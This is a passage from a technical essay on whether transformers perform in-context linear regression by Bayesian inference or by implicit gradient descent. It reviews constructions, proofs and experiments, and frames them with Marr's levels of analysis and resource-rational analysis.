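The layer has changed the data instead of storing the weight 0.4 in any of the vectors. The output slots of the two examples now hold 0.6 and 0.7, the errors that remain after the step. A second layer with the same matrices uses these errors to move the prediction to 1.8, the result of the second gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues hypothesized instead that the network holds an estimate of the weights in its vectors. Their construction, published in parallel, needed a chain of layers with feedforward blocks for a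 single step, although that step included the shrinkage from a ridge penalty.

### What training found

A construction shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on noise-free regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing new tasks at every training step. They compared the trained layer with their construction, whose step size they tuned on 10,000 tasks.

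The trained layer and the constructed one gave almost the same predictions on new tasks. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling factor, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse by the same amount. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been applied only once in training. With some damping, its loss fell just as it does over repeated gradient steps.

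Deeper models, with two and five layers, generally beat the same number of plain gradient descent steps. They matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by $I - \gamma XX^\top$ at each step, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most, which evens out the variation across directions and speeds up descent. To match the five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a step size and a $\gamma$ for every layer.

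They also relaxed the assumption that each token contains both the input and the output of an example. When $x_i$ and $y_i$ were separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer apparently had to copy each output next to its input, which it learned to do only with softmax.

These experiments are evidence for gradient descent and, in the one-layer case, against Bayesian prediction. With ten noise-free examples and ten weights to estimate, the Bayes predictor has no error, but one gradient step leaves a large error.

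### The best that one layer can do

Two papers from 2023 explain why training leads a single linear layer to gradient descent when the loss favors the posterior mean. The clearer account for this purpose is by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. They draw inputs and task weights from standard Gaussians and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the outputs. A linear layer's prediction is linear in the new input, so it has an effective weight vector $\tilde w$ that depends on the prompt. They prove that

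$$\text{training loss} = C + \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde w - \hat w\|^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\sigma^2$ and $C$ doesn't depend on the layer. Training therefore pushes the layer towards the Bayes predictor. The layer can't get there, because its output is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt and the ridge formula contains an inverse. The closest it can get is

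$$\tilde w = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat w^\top X^\top y]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top y\|^2},$$

which is one gradient step from zero. (From here on, $\eta$ is the step size for the summed error, so it already includes the division by $N$.) For these data the formula works out to $\eta = 1/(N + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$. In other words, gradient descent is the best available approximation to the Bayesian answer for a network of this shape.

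The approximation is poor on short prompts. Without noise, the best single layer has an error of $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. With $d = 20$ dimensions and $N = 20$ examples, the error is 0.51, all of which is Bayes gap. With 200 examples, the error is still 0.10.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treat noise-free tasks whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The best single layer then performs a preconditioned step, which means that it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix and so gives each direction its own step size. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, the step size in that direction (for the averaged error) is

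$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac1N\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Suppose the inputs vary in two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With 1,000 examples, the step sizes are 0.249 and 0.994, almost exactly one over the variance, and a single step lands near the right answer. With ten examples, they shrink to 0.204 and 0.625 because ten examples give an unreliable estimate of the gradient. Ahn and colleagues compare the second term in the denominator to a regularizer. Training fixes the matrix of step sizes, so it reflects the average spread of inputs in pretraining. Ridge regression instead inverts a matrix computed from the particular prompt, and the two agree only when the prompt is long enough for the spread of its inputs to resemble that average.

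The architecture matters more here than the family of tasks. Mahankali and colleagues also consider outputs that depend nonlinearly on the inputs, for instance through a neural network with random weights. The best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. It cannot represent the nonlinear structure that a Bayes predictor for such tasks would use.

### More steps, with a penalty

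Several layers can reduce the remaining gap, provided that they descend the right loss. The ridge solution minimizes $\tfrac12\|y - Xw\|^2 + \tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$, and a gradient step on this loss is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big[(X^\top X + \lambda I)\,w - X^\top y\big].$$

The two-point data have $X^\top X = 5$, $X^\top y = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from zero gives 0.4, 0.59, 0.68 and 0.72 in its first four steps, approaching the posterior mean of 0.762. Each step multiplies the distance to the posterior mean by $1 - 0.1 \times 5.25 = 0.475$, so after seven steps the distance is below one percent of its initial value.

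In several dimensions, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of $X^\top X$, a direction in which the matrix only stretches a vector. The eigenvalue $s$ is the amount of stretching, and it measures how much information the examples give about the task's weight in that direction. Each step multiplies the distance to the ridge solution in that direction by $1 - \eta(s+\lambda)$. Descent converges if $\eta$ is below $2/(s+\lambda)$ for the largest eigenvalue, but it is slow in directions where $s + \lambda$ is small. In a direction with $s = 0.1$, the factor in our example would be 0.965, and getting within one percent would take about 130 steps. Language models have far fewer layers than that, which makes preconditioning and variants such as GD++ useful.

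No fixed number of these steps gives the ridge answer on every prompt. Along each eigenvector of $X^\top X$, with eigenvalue $s$, taking $k$ steps from zero multiplies the component of $X^\top y$ by a polynomial in $s$, while ridge regression multiplies it by $1/(s+\lambda)$. These factors can agree at a few values of $s$, but the eigenvalues change from prompt to prompt.

### Stopping early, without a penalty

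The construction of von Oswald and colleagues has no penalty. On the two-point data its iterates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, which pass close to the posterior mean of 0.762 as they approach the least-squares answer of 0.8. This suggests that having few layers could give a network the effect of a prior without a penalty.

The idea that stopping an iteration early acts like a penalty is much older than transformers. Santos (1996), in *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration for general ill-posed problems*, proved that regularized solutions of linear systems are equivalent to truncated runs of certain iterative methods, extending earlier work by H. E. Fleming. For plain gradient descent one can compute the equivalent penalty directly. Let $c$ be the component of $X^\top y$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$. Starting from zero, $k$ steps give

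$$w_k = \frac{c}{s}\big[1 - (1-\eta s)^k\big],$$

and ridge regression gives $c/(s+\lambda)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda(s) = \frac{s\,(1-\eta s)^k}{1-(1-\eta s)^k}.$$

In the two-point example ($s = 5$, $\eta = 0.1$), the implied penalties after one to five steps are 5, 1.67, 0.71, 0.33 and 0.16. The correct value of 0.25 lies between those for the fourth and fifth steps.

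The problem is that $\lambda$ depends on $s$, which cannot be seen from a single direction. The table compares four steps of descent with ridge regression at a fixed penalty of 0.33, chosen so that the two agree at $s = 5$. Both methods shrink the least-squares answer, and the last two columns give the fraction that each one keeps.

| Eigenvalue $s$ | Implied penalty after four steps | Fraction kept by four steps | Fraction kept by ridge regression |
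|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Early stopping almost ignores the data in poorly measured directions and fits them nearly completely in well-measured ones. A Gaussian prior corresponds to a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so a penalty that varies with $s$ corresponds to a prior variance that varies with $s$, and therefore with the prompt. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and a network always takes four gradient steps of size 0.1. On the prompt (1, 1.0) alone, where $s = 1$, its answer is the posterior mean under a prior variance of 0.13. Adding (2, 1.5) to the prompt raises that prior variance to 0.75. A Bayesian has no reason to revise the prior like this, because the inputs in these tasks are independent of the weights.

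After one step, the implied penalty is $1/\eta - s$, so a single linear attention layer gives exactly the ridge prediction with penalty matrix $I/\eta - X^\top X$. If an eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ exceeds $1/\eta$, the penalty along its eigenvector is negative and no Gaussian prior corresponds to it.

So finite descent is Bayesian only under a prior that depends on the context, but this need not make it much less accurate than ridge regression. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compare ridge regression at $\lambda = 1/t$ with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, stopped at time $t$. They prove that the expected squared error of gradient flow is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the inputs. The two are close because they shrink the least-squares answer by similar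 amounts. Gradient flow keeps a fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$ of it and ridge regression keeps $ts/(1+ts)$, and these fractions never differ by more than about 0.2. Transformer layers take finite steps, so the bound applies to them only loosely. Still, it means that a network's average error is a weak test of whether it computes a ridge solution or stops descent early. Prompts with some poorly measured directions are a better test.

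### Curves and predictive variance

The same iteration works for the Gaussian-process tasks of the last section if one tracks predictions instead of weights. Let $u(x)$ be the current prediction at $x$. One penalized gradient step becomes

$$u(x) \leftarrow (1-\eta\sigma^2)\,u(x) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(x_i, x)\,\big(y_i - u(x_i)\big).$$

This is Richardson iteration, a method for solving linear equations that goes back to a 1911 paper. With the kernel $\kappa(x,x') = xx'$, it reproduces the weights 0.4, 0.59 and 0.68 on the two-point data.

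Kang and colleagues build a transformer that runs one step of this iteration per layer. Attention computes the sum over examples, with the kernel in place of the dot product. An additional learned connection applies the penalty by multiplying the running prediction by $1 - \eta\sigma^2$. Because this shrinks the prediction but not $y_i$, each token must store the two separately, whereas von Oswald's layout stores only their difference.

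The predictive variance comes almost free. Its formula contains the same inverse as the mean, multiplied by the kernel values $k_x$ instead of the outputs $y$, so the network runs the same iteration twice in parallel, once with each as targets. For the two-point data and a new input of 3, the successive values are:

| Steps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 2.61 |
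| 3 | 2.04 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Exact posterior | 2.29 | 0.68 |

After four steps the mean is 5% too low, but the variance is 64% too high. A network that runs this procedure with too few layers would be underconfident on such a prompt even when its point predictions look nearly Bayesian.

Kang and colleagues prove that the error in both quantities falls exponentially with the number of layers $L$, in proportion to $\exp(-\eta(s_{\min}+\sigma^2)L)$, where $s_{\min}$ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $K$. This worst-case guarantee is weak when the noise is small and some inputs nearly coincide. For the two-point data, the guaranteed reduction is only 2.5% per layer, while the actual error falls by more than half.

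Longer prompts create a different problem, because a step size that training has fixed for short prompts can be far too large for them. With ten copies of each of the two examples, $s = 50$, and the same step size of 0.1 would multiply the error by about −4 at each step, so the prediction would diverge. Dividing the attention weights by their sum, as softmax does, keeps the effective step in range. In the simulations of Kang and colleagues, networks without this normalization failed on prompts longer than those in pretraining, while networks with it stayed stable.

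Their construction assumes a modified layer with direct access to the sums by which attention divides. In the same year, Yan and colleagues need only ordinary softmax attention and feedforward blocks. Softmax applied to negative squared distances gives the Gaussian kernel with each row divided by its sum, and this division acts as a preconditioner. A dummy token lets the network recover the sum, and the feedforward blocks approximate the multiplications and divisions within each token. For an error of at most $\epsilon$ on $N$ examples, the depth grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and the width of the feedforward blocks like $\sqrt{N/\epsilon}$.

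Without noise, the penalty is zero, and unpenalized gradient descent converges to the posterior mean as the number of steps goes to infinity. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (Mishra, Patel and Tewari, 2025) extends this result to prompts in which every input and output is a function, such as the state of a physical system at two different times. The predictor in that paper becomes Bayes-optimal as the transformer's depth goes to infinity.

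### Where the descent starts

Every calculation so far started from zero, and the Gaussian prior was centered on zero too. Under a prior with mean $w_*$, the posterior mean becomes

$$w_* + (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top(y - Xw_*),$$

which is ridge regression on whatever the prior mean fails to explain. For gradient descent, the natural counterpart is to start at $w_*$. If the prior mean in the two-point example is 1 instead of 0, the posterior mean is 0.81. One unpenalized step of size 0.1 from 1 gives 0.9, while one from zero gives 0.4.

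*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows, for noise-free regression, that a linear attention layer has difficulty starting gradient descent from the prior mean $w_*$. The output slot of the new input normally contains zero. The layer can add a sum over the examples to it, but cannot put the prior mean's prediction, $w_*^\top x$, there. The error of a plain step from zero exceeds that of a step from the prior mean by $\|w_*\|^2(d+1)/(N+d+1)$, which is about half of $\|w_*\|^2$ with ten dimensions and ten examples.

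Xie, Yuan and colleagues tested whether extra capacity would help by training layers with several attention sums in parallel, called heads. The loss fell until there were 11 heads, one more than the number of dimensions, and then stayed flat above the loss of one gradient step from the prior mean. They prove that heads beyond $d+1$ can't lower the loss. The remaining gap grew linearly with $\|w_*\|^2$ and disappeared when the prior mean was zero. When they added a single trainable vector $v$ and filled the empty slot with $v^\top x$, one head was enough to match gradient descent.

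One of their theorems is that for prompts of unlimited length, the training loss has no point of zero gradient unless the prior mean is zero. This is harder to accept, because with standard Gaussian inputs and no noise, the average of $y_i x_i$ over a very long prompt tends to the task's weight vector, whatever the prior. One head can compute that average, so its error tends to zero, the lowest value a squared error can have. The experiments with short prompts, where a good starting point matters most, are better evidence for the gap.

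This failure is specific to a single simplified layer. Transformers with a feedforward block can store the prior mean in that block, and *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that multi-layer transformers can run preconditioned gradient descent from any starting point. In Bayesian terms, the starting point is part of the prior, which pretraining has to encode in the weights.

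Xie, Yuan and colleagues also tried the idea on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models scored the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 after seeing ten scored pairs. In one condition, the prompt also contained an initial guess for every pair and an instruction to improve on the guess for the new pair. Over 100 runs, the guesses lowered the squared error of both models. On a conference poster, Xie, Yuan and colleagues write that the models "exploit initialization as a learned prior". The experiment doesn't support such a specific interpretation, because the guesses came from a small network that they had trained on true similarity scores. The guesses therefore added useful information to the prompt, which would help almost any prediction method.

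### What a transformer can implement and what it does implement

Most of these results are proofs that some choice of weights would make a transformer run a certain algorithm. But the same architecture can run many algorithms. Mahankali and colleagues list other constructions from the same period, including one for Newton's method and one that updates a matrix inverse as each example arrives. All of them can produce something close to the ridge prediction, so the existence of one construction is no evidence that a trained network uses it.

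The evidence is strongest for a single linear attention layer, whose weights can be set to perform one step of gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues prove that these weights minimize the training loss, and von Oswald and colleagues found them in trained models. Mahankali and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that training with very small steps reaches these weights. However, this is partly due to the architecture. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) shows that if some of the layer's parameters are fixed at zero, the layer can only compute one gradient step with some matrix as the step size, so training only has to choose the matrix.

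Results for softmax attention are less precise. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) describes a single softmax head as both one gradient step and a one-step Bayesian estimate. This result applies in the limit of infinitely long prompts and determines the direction of the output but not its size. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the output's direction generally differs from that of the posterior mean.

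The evidence is weaker still for deeper networks. For two linear layers, Ahn and colleagues characterize the minimum only under restrictions on the weights. For more layers, they prove only that certain gradient-descent solutions are critical points, where the loss is flat but might not be lowest, although their trained three-layer networks did have the predicted structure. In the five-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues, the outputs matched GD++, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. Yan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on Gaussian-process tasks and found that the predictions they could extract from successive layers moved towards exact kernel ridge regression. When they compared the layers with five classical solvers, the late layers resembled all five about equally, as expected when every solver converges to the same answer.

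## Conceptual argument: what is computed and how it is computed

Five solvers that reach the same answer compute the same function in different ways. The two explanations could both be right in a similar way, since the Bayesian one would describe the function that a network computes and the optimization-based one would describe the steps it uses to compute it. Several recent authors reconcile them in this way. Their argument works well for a network that gets very close to the exact answer, but it is harder to apply to one that stops short of that answer, because such a network computes a different function.

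### Marr's three levels

The distinction comes from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr explained it with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*.

The computational level describes what a cash register does and why. It adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition. The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers, such as in Arabic numerals, and the procedure it uses to add them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, which may be the same for a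 child with a pencil as for the wires in the register.

| Level | Cash register | In-context linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition, because of how prices must combine | The posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, because it minimizes the training loss |
| Algorithmic | Arabic numerals, adding from the right and carrying | A weight vector or one coefficient per example, found by matrix inversion, gradient descent or Richardson iteration |
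| Implementation | Wheels, wires, transistors | Attention weights and feedforward blocks |

With squared error and Gaussian tasks, each prompt has one prediction that minimizes the expected training loss, and we can derive it without looking inside the network. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the training objective for language models too, because people wrote it and understand it much better than the network's internals.

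The formula for ridge regression defines only an answer, which can be computed in several ways, although the name sounds like a procedure. Gradient descent is a procedure, but running it for four steps from zero also determines an output for every prompt, so it defines a function too, and a different one from ridge regression.

Marr also warned that an explanation has to be at the right level for the observation. The physical mechanisms of the eye explain afterimages, but an explanation of an ambiguous cube drawing has to include its two plausible interpretations. Results on in-context learning also need explanations at different levels. Extra examples didn't help the networks that Xie, Liang and colleagues pretrained on a single concept, because there was nothing to infer. This explanation would hold for any architecture. A single linear attention layer, however, has a large error on short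 noise-free prompts because its architecture can't compute a matrix inverse.

### What matching outputs can show

Take the prompt (1, 1.0), (2, 1.5) again, with noise variance 0.25 and an $N(0,1)$ prior. The posterior mean of the weight is 0.762, and at least four procedures lead to it:

- Matrix inversion, which in one dimension is a single division.
- Gradient descent on the penalized loss, or Richardson iteration on one coefficient per example, which gives the same running predictions but stores two numbers instead of one.
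- Updating after each example, which gives 0.8 after the first and 0.762 after the second.
- Listing thousands of candidate weights, reweighting each by Bayes' rule and averaging them, which gets as close as one likes.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that Bayes' rule can specify the ideal solution to a problem or describe a process for solving it. Behavior that agrees with the rule doesn't establish that a system follows this process, because the system could approximate the solution well without going through a list of hypotheses and weighing them.

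Final outputs can't distinguish procedures that compute the same function exactly, because those procedures agree on every prompt. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) make the general point for psychology in *Resource-rational analysis*, arguing that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behavior. Matching outputs are still good evidence of which function a network computes. A network whose predictions stay close to the posterior mean on a wide range of new prompts probably computes something close to it.

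A claim about the algorithm needs more than this. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue that without some interpretation of a trained network's internals, we can say only trivial things at the algorithmic level, namely that its vectors are the representation and the forward pass is the algorithm. They also criticize Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), who applied Marr's levels to a game-playing network in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* and treated its training method as the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar object that this describes how the network learned, not what the trained network does. The two are especially easy to confuse for in-context learning because gradient descent may occur twice. Pretraining uses it to set the network's weights, and according to the optimization-based explanation, the network then performs gradient descent on the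 examples in the prompt while those weights stay fixed.

When procedures are inexact, their outputs provide evidence about the algorithm. Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when they are pushed to their limits or lack information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain doesn't use the first and that the second is roughly right.

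### The best procedure for a limited machine

The Bayesian explanation resembles rational analysis, a method from psychology. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) asks whether we can predict human cognition by assuming it responds optimally to the demands of the environment. The researcher states the system's goal, models its environment, assumes as little as possible about its computing limits, derives the optimal behavior and compares it with the data. Anderson stressed that the predictions come from the statistics of the environment rather than an assumed structure of the mind. For an in-context learner, the goal is to minimize the training loss and the environment is the distribution of prompts. The designers of a regression experiment choose both, whereas psychologists studying people have to guess at them.

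Lieder and Griffiths argue that rational analysis can't explain errors that come from limited time and computing power. They propose resource-rational analysis, which involves finding the best procedure under those limits. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using strategies that "make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources". The idea comes from artificial intelligence, where a program is bounded-optimal for an architecture if no other program the architecture can run does better.

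The definition also applies to networks. The Bayes predictor minimizes the expected loss over all functions, whereas a bounded-optimal network minimizes it over the functions its architecture can compute. By Wakayama and Suzuki's risk identity, this network has the smallest Bayes gap the architecture allows. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma had in effect already found the bounded-optimal program for a single linear attention layer on Gaussian tasks, which is one gradient step with a particular step size. This kind of analysis joins the computational and algorithmic levels because it derives both the procedure and its errors from the loss and the architecture.

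Resource-rational analysis also covers cases where each step of computation carries a penalty instead of there being a fixed limit. In the two-example prompt with a new input of 3, the exact prediction is the posterior mean, 2.29. The squared distance from it is 5.22 before any gradient step, and 1.18, 0.27, 0.06 and 0.01 after one to four steps. If the penalty per step equals 0.1 units of squared error, the third step is worth taking and the fourth isn't, so the resource-rational answer is 2.04. An ordinary transformer can't save effort this way, since every prompt passes through all its layers. But language models can choose how many extra tokens to generate before answering, as Ku and colleagues mention.

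### Three ways of combining the accounts

Ku and colleagues use the Bayesian solution mainly as a benchmark. They think knowing the ideal answer is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's departures from the ideal are clues to its algorithm. They therefore assume very little about the mechanism, which they would study separately, partly by intervening on the network.

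Fan makes the stronger claim that the results on gradient descent in transformers are best understood as "algorithmic realizations of the Bayesian predictor". In this account, pretraining amortizes inference, doing the computation in advance so that the network can map a prompt to an approximate posterior prediction in a single pass. Fan adds that the transformer does not explicitly perform gradient descent "in parameter space" when it answers. If "parameter space" means the network's own weights, this is true by definition, but the layers could still be updating an estimate of the task by gradient descent. If Fan means that no gradient descent occurs at all, that is a claim about the algorithm, and the argument that the Bayes predictor minimizes the loss does not support it.

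The mathematics of Yan and colleagues separates the roles of the two views most clearly. They say they rely on the Bayesian view for the target of pretraining and on the algorithmic view for learning it. The target is the posterior mean of a quantity such as the average effect of a treatment. To show that a network of moderate size can approximate it, they construct one in which an attention head averages $K$ features of the data and the network then runs a fixed number of gradient-type and Richardson steps. Here $K$ is the number of coefficients needed to describe a simulated population. Because this procedure is compact, the number of parameters and the number of simulated datasets need to grow only like $K^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

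This explains why a transformer can learn the Bayesian answer, but it doesn't show that a trained one uses these steps. Yan and colleagues also prove that if the guarantee has to hold for one fixed population, instead of for most populations drawn from the prior, the sufficient number of simulated datasets grows exponentially with $K^2$. The loss is an average over simulated datasets, so it mainly controls the error on common kinds of dataset. So even if the Bayes predictor is the target for every input, the pretrained network may be far from it on rare ones.

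### Is everything Bayesian under some prior?

A Bayesian prediction depends on the prior, so a researcher who can choose the prior after seeing a network's behavior can fit almost any behavior. Suppose the network's prediction for the two-example prompt implies a weight of 0.5. This is far from 0.762, but it is the posterior mean under an $N(0, 0.083)$ prior. A weight of 0.9, which is above the least-squares value of 0.8, is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and variance 0.05. A single Gaussian prior may not fit several prompts at once, but the researcher can try many other priors.

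The claim that a model is Bayesian becomes empty if the hypotheses can also be chosen freely. Any model that predicts a sequence item by item defines a probability distribution over whole sequences, and its predictions are the conditional probabilities under that distribution. Every such model therefore predicts exactly as a Bayesian would who was certain from the start that this distribution generates the data.

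Critics of rational analysis made a similar complaint, calling its models just-so stories in which the theorist invents an environment to fit the data. Anderson and a colleague responded for the memory model by measuring a real environment. They counted how words recur in *New York Times* headlines and found statistics similar to those the model had assumed.

The same remedy works for networks, where researchers can fix the prior from the training data before looking at the outputs. In regression experiments, the researchers generate the tasks, so they know the training-task prior and the true-task prior in advance. In the earlier example with three training tasks, the two priors gave weights of 0.811 and 0.762, and a network that answers 0.5 would match neither. Some freedom remains, since a researcher could pick whichever of the two fits better, and there is a dispute about whether a network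 that follows the wider prior is "non-Bayesian". But the researcher can no longer choose from an unlimited number of priors.

The remedy is harder to apply to large language models because nobody can write down their priors. One option is to measure a relevant frequency independently of the model. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, a much more common number in text, and 17% of the time when it was 29. Another option is to estimate the prior from the model's own answers, as some of the same researchers did for GPT-4's assumptions about how long things last. This can reveal what the model assumes, but testing the estimate requires answers to new prompts.

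Some tests of whether a network's predictions are Bayesian do not require choosing a prior. Fan bases the Bayesian account on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples within a task carries no information. A theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti implies that such data can be described by a prior over tasks, with the examples drawn independently from one task. The exact Bayes predictor then ignores the order, so if shuffling the examples changes a network's prediction, no prior of this kind makes that prediction exactly Bayesian. Ku and colleagues also report that GPT-4's probability judgments about logically related events systematically violate identities that hold under every prior, such as $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$.

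Fan treats order effects as algorithmic deviations from the ideal. This may well be correct, but it can protect the Bayesian account from any contrary evidence. The cognitive scientist Richard Lewis notes that appealing to the limits of the mechanism is a standard way to explain gaps between ideal and actual behavior. The appeal is convincing if someone has specified the mechanism beforehand and it predicts the deviation that occurs. Otherwise it can be adjusted to fit almost any deviation, as a freely chosen prior can.

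### When the algorithm changes the function

A second objection is that the levels are not independent, but Marr never claimed that they were. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he called them "nearly independent" and wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. By 1982 he described them as "coupled, but only loosely".

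What a cash register computes depends little on how it computes it, because every correct algorithm gives the same totals. The dependence is stronger when the hardware is limited. A register with room for only four digits turns 9,999 + 1 into 0, so strictly speaking it doesn't compute addition. We can still sensibly call it an adding machine, because it gives the correct total for every ordinary bill and its four-digit limit explains the exceptions.

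Whether a transformer can be said to implement the Bayes predictor despite its errors depends on how large the errors are and where they occur. Many steps of penalized gradient descent reach the ridge solution almost exactly, so "algorithmic realization" is accurate in that case. After only a few steps, the errors can be large even on ordinary prompts, and the prior that would justify them changes with the context. The output of a single linear attention layer is exactly one gradient step, and calling the layer a realization of the Bayes predictor obscures this.

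Ku and colleagues are right that a rough Bayesian model can be useful. But an algorithm that stops early predicts different outputs from the Bayesian model. The Bayesian and optimization accounts are therefore complementary when the network has nearly converged to the posterior mean, and they conflict when it hasn't.

Resource-rational analysis accepts the coupling, since it derives the function from the limits. However, it also leaves the analyst free to choose the limits. A network's depth and width are known, but limits that come from too little training data, or from training that didn't find the best weights, are harder to specify in advance.

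### Observations that could tell the procedures apart

Unusual prompts can help identify the procedure a network uses, because different procedures fail on them in different ways. Suppose we triple both the inputs and the outputs of the two examples, which leaves the underlying weight unchanged. Ridge regression with the same penalty now estimates the weight as 0.796. Gradient descent with its old step size of 0.1 gives 3.6 after one step and −9.1 after two. A network that had learned gradient descent with a fixed step size should make similar errors. Failure alone would be weak evidence of this, because the feedforward blocks in any network may be accurate only over the range of values seen in training. The errors would also need to have the size and sign that algorithm produces.

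Depth gives a second test. An iterative procedure should have a larger error with fewer layers, and the error should shrink slowly in directions about which the examples carry little information. The slow shrinkage is the more useful sign, since almost any procedure would benefit from extra layers. One can also compare intermediate values. On the two-example prompt, gradient descent passes through 0.4 and 0.59, while updating after each example starts at 0.8.

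Ku and colleagues distinguish finding information in a network's vectors from showing that the network uses it. For example, a researcher might be able to read a gradient-descent estimate out of some layer even though later layers ignore it. The most direct test of whether the network uses the estimate is to change something inside the network, as activation patching does by replacing part of the internal state and recording what happens to the output.

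The expected result of such an experiment can be calculated from the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. On the two-example prompt with a new input of 3, the second layer uses the examples' remaining errors, 0.6 and 0.7, to raise the prediction from 1.2 to 1.8. If the researcher overwrites the 0.6 with zero, the prediction should rise only to 1.62. If it still reaches 1.8, the network isn't running this algorithm, even if its outputs on unaltered prompts match gradient descent exactly.

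## Experiments that vary network depth

Depth limits how many sequential steps a network can take, so adding or removing layers tests whether a transformer works step by step. Akyürek and colleagues ran this test in 2022 and also proposed that the network holds a small model of the task in its vectors.

### Which textbook method each network resembles

They trained transformers of different depths and widths on linear regression tasks with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian weight vectors. They then compared the trained networks with a list of textbook methods:

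- averaging the outputs of the nearest examples;
- one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each example;
- one gradient step on all the examples together;
- ridge regression with various penalties, including zero, which gives least squares.

One comparison used the squared difference between the network's predictions and each method's. The other compared weight vectors. The network answered many new inputs after a fixed set of examples, and the weight vector that best fit those answers was compared with the one each method produces.

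Large networks came close to the Bayes predictor. On noise-free tasks they matched least squares, and when there were fewer examples than dimensions, they matched the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. With noisy outputs, they best matched ridge regression with a penalty equal to the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. The networks had to learn this ratio from their training prompts.

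The networks converged to the Bayes predictor only at large widths and depths, while smaller ones matched other methods. On noise-free tasks, networks with one layer were closest to one step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

The ridge result is easy to overinterpret. Without noise the Bayesian penalty is zero, so a three-layer network that behaves like ridge regression is not doing Bayesian inference under the prior it was trained on. The match may also depend on which methods the network was compared with, since none of them took several gradient steps on all the examples. On the two-point data from earlier sections, four plain gradient steps give the same weight as ridge regression with a penalty of one third, so a network that took those steps would be classified as "ridge regression"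 in this comparison.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small models that read a chosen quantity out of the transformer's vectors. The probes recovered $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weight vector from the late layers, where both were encoded nonlinearly. The researchers called this evidence preliminary. It shows that the networks compute quantities such as $X^\top y$, but $X^\top y$ is both the first gradient step from zero (up to scale) and a factor in the ridge formula, so finding it doesn't favor one method over the other.

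### The capacity hypothesis

Panwar and colleagues asked why gradient descent would appear when the training loss favors the Bayes predictor. They suggested that gradient descent may provide "the best approximation to Bayesian inference within the capacity constraints". If so, training pushes both shallow and deep networks towards the Bayes predictor, and a shallow network learns the closest approximation its layers can compute.

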